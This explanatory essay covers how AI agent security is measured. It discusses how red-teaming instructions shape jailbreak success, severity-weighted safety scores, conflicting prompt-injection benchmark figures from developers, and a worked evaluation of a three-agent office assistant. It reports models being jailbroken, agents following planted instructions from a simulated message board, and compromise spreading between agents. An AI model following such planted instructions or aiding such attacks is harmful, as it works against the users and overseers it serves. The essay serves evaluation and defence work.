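Red-teaming instructions tell attackers what to look for before anyone judges their attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of these instructions matters. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, the range of risks and whether they defined harm. Their length ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

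They took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model adapt each one to three kinds of harm: physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy. Each adaptation had three versions that named the harm in different levels of detail, making 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

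| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Named a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a subcategory | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The small recovery at the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds, more detail lowered the success rate. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent did when they named a specific, serious harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the specific requests triggered refusals, while broader instructions led to prompts that the model didn't detect as dangerous.

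They then used a statistical model to compare these effects with the effect of changing the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. From a starting rate of 15 per cent, these changes would raise the success rate to 18.0 and 18.8 per cent respectively. A tester who compares two models under different instructions could therefore mistake an effect of the instructions for a difference between the models.

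The results for examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and level of detail, but whether a set of instructions had examples and definitions depended on the original. With only five originals, something else about the ones with examples may have made the attacks more successful. The study also relied on one judge model, which scored answers from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or above as a success. The main patterns appeared again when a stronger model wrote the attacks and when it was the target.

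The experiment was on jailbreaking, so the exact effects may not carry over to injections that an agent finds in its mail. But prompt injection tests also depend on instructions, such as the attack goals that OpenAI gives GPT-Red. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or describing them along the 13 dimensions when the full text would help real attackers. They also point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

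### Severity

An attack success rate gives a misplaced newsletter the same weight as a stolen customer list. In their framework for accidental failures, Rabanser and colleagues include severity in the safety score:

safety score = 1 − (probability of a violation × mean severity of violations)

A violation is a breach of a rule, such as exposing personal data or charging the wrong amount. A language model classifies each one as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a task contains several violations, only the most severe counts.

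Suppose one agent commits a violation in 2 per cent of tasks, always of the highest severity, while another does so in 8 per cent, always of the lowest. Both score 0.98, because 0.02 × 1 and 0.08 × 0.25 both equal 0.02. In 1,000 tasks, the first agent causes 20 serious incidents and the second causes 80 minor ones.

The scores match only because the highest weight is four times the lowest. If a minor violation cost $10 to correct and a serious one cost $10,000, the expected cost per task would be $200 for the first agent and 80 cents for the second. A tester who uses fixed weights should state them and give the number of violations at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

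Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because they regard safety violations as a "tail phenomenon", meaning rare events that an average can hide. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of the other three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in 1 per cent of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.90 to 0.92. They recommend treating safety as a separate hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

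The same argument counts against relying on the safety score alone, since it also averages over tasks and severity levels. The researchers partly address this by also publishing violations by severity. The average is even less informative under attack, because an attacker can choose the most damaging goal and keep trying.

### What developers report

Developers publish many of their security results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its executive summary that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reports. Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls the model "more resistant". In the card's tests of agents, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5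 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Resisting planted instructions and refusing harmful requests therefore need separate scores.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark results for the earlier Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against it 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time.

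OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts per scenario. The test used 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026, and the version of Astra tested had safeguards enabled. The attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0 per cent in one company's results and 27.0 per cent in the other's, although both used the same test maker and number of attempts. The attacks or settings may have differed, and OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions. This gap makes a direct comparison of Opus 5's 2.0 per cent with Astra's 8.5 per cent unreliable.

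GPT-5.6 Sol can serve as a rough common reference for the two tests. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the first test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the second. This suggests that Opus 5 resists attacks better than Astra, but comparing them through one shared model can't correct for every difference in attacks and safeguards between the tests.

OpenAI's internal test counts individual attempts by GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injection succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 per cent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol was the least robust of the three on this test but the most robust in the Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security quotes, so the models' ranking depends on the test.

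Astra's rate in the internal test was 0.21 per cent, an 18-fold improvement on Sol, compared with about threefold in the Gray Swan test. The two tests use different attacks and count success differently, so the gains needn't match. Astra's training also continued OpenAI's GPT-Red approach, so some of the larger gain may be specific to that attacker, as with GPT-5.6. The Gray Swan test avoids this problem, but it uses a fixed list of attacks.

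Scores also depend on the setting and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment across 200 attempts. When it controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

The best available figures for Gemini 4 Argon come from a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin and colleagues. They are the share of scenarios in which an adaptive attacker succeeds when the usual safeguards are absent.

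| Result | Attacker | What the rate counts | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's results: 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards: 8.5% | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's results: 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | GPT-Red | Successful individual attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red: 3.77% |
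| Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards: 78.6% | Anthropic's test | At least one success in 200 attempts | The same model with safeguards: 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon without safeguards: 34% | Adaptive attacker | Scenarios beaten within 320 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 90% |

Readers can reasonably compare results along a row but not down the first column, where Astra would rank first or second depending on which of its two results they used.

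Developers have no equally common test for failures among agents. OpenAI describes a test in which an agent doing a browsing task can reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and followed none. OpenAI had noticed internally that agents working for the same user in the same coding program communicated with each other, and it cautions that these measurements don't capture that. A company that runs a group of agents this way would need to test it separately.

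### A worked profile

Suppose a company wants to test an office assistant made of three agents. The mail agent reads incoming messages, the file agent searches and edits documents, and the orchestrator assigns the work and sends replies. In the threat model, the attacker is an outsider who can send email, see the assistant's replies and make 100 attempts per scenario.

The tester runs each of 200 different tasks normally, with tool faults, and with an attack. The assistant completes 170 normally and 160 with faults. On the first attack attempt, it completes 150 without doing anything for the attacker. The attacker then keeps adapting until an attack works or all 100 attempts have failed. In a separate test, the tester compromises the mail agent directly in 100 scenarios and records how often the mail agent then compromises the orchestrator. People confirm every success the judge flags.

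| Measurement | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental robustness | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Secure success | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Attack success, 1 try | 2% (4 of 200) | 0.8 to 5.0% |
| Attack success, 10 tries | 11% (22 of 200) | 7 to 16% |
| Attack success, 100 tries | 29% (58 of 200) | 23 to 36% |
| Coverage | 30 of 34 known techniques tried, 9 worked | 4 untested; each of the 21 that failed could still work in up to 5% of attempts |
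| Spread from mail agent to orchestrator | 15% (15 of 100) | 9 to 23% |
| Worst severity | Private file sent outside the company (weight 1), in 1.5% of scenarios (3 of 200) | 0.5 to 4.3% |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. Accidental robustness and secure success are ratios to normal performance, 160 / 170 and 150 / 170, and their intervals allow for each task appearing in both conditions. With faults, the assistant failed 18 tasks it had completed under normal conditions and completed 8 it had failed. With attacks, those numbers were 26 and 6. The intervals for attack success are based on one result per scenario, however many attempts the attacker made, so 20,000 attempts don't count as 20,000 independent results.

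Coverage has no ordinary confidence interval, because nobody has a random sample of all possible techniques. The 5 per cent limit assumes that the tester made 60 independent attempts with each technique that failed. It doesn't apply to the four untested techniques or to any that the catalogue leaves out.

The spread figure assumes the mail agent is already compromised. Multiplying it by the attack success rate would be wrong, since attacks that compromise the mail agent may be unusually good or bad at persuading the orchestrator. The intervals don't account for successful attacks that the judge missed, so the true attack success rates could be somewhat higher.

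### One score or several

The main argument for a single score is that the company has to make one decision, whether to use the assistant. An agreed formula also gives a vendor less freedom to advertise only the best of eight results. More measurements also bring more chances for error. If the seven intervals in the profile were independent, at least one would fail to contain its true value about 30 per cent of the time.

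A single score can make different systems look identical. Averaging the assistant's accidental robustness (0.94), secure success (0.88), resistance to 100 attempts (0.71) and resistance to spread (0.85) gives 0.845. A second assistant with scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.95 and 0.85 has the same average. Attackers with 100 tries beat the first in 29 per cent of scenarios and the second in 5 per cent. A company whose assistant reads strangers' mail might prefer the second, while a company whose assistant reads only internal documents might prefer the first, because it completes more work when tools fail.

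A developer could also raise the average by improving the easiest part. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can game reliability metrics and use good scores to justify releasing a system too early. They calculate an overall score but advise users to examine the individual metrics that matter for their purpose. Bousetouane's tests of agents in customer support, medicine and other areas back this advice. The strong agents rarely did badly on every metric, but they were weak on particular ones or failed at particular points in a conversation.

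The company can still reach a clear decision from a profile if it sets limits before the test. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to full use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. Suppose the company requires both ratios to be at least 0.80, attack success after 100 tries to be at most 35 per cent, and highest-severity violations to occur in at most 5 per cent of scenarios. To allow for chance, it applies each limit to the worse end of that score's interval.

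The assistant passes on both ratios and severity, but it fails overall because the interval for 100 tries extends to 36 per cent. If the company tested 400 scenarios and again found a 29 per cent rate, the interval would extend to about 34 per cent, and the assistant would pass. The company could instead stop the orchestrator from sending files outside. That would lower the worst severity, but the company would need to test again how many tasks the assistant could still complete.

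After any such change, earlier results may no longer hold. Pan and colleagues therefore advise developers to record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects. If the company replaced only the mail agent's model, it would have to repeat the spread test as well as the attacks, because the new model might write messages that the orchestrator is more likely to trust.
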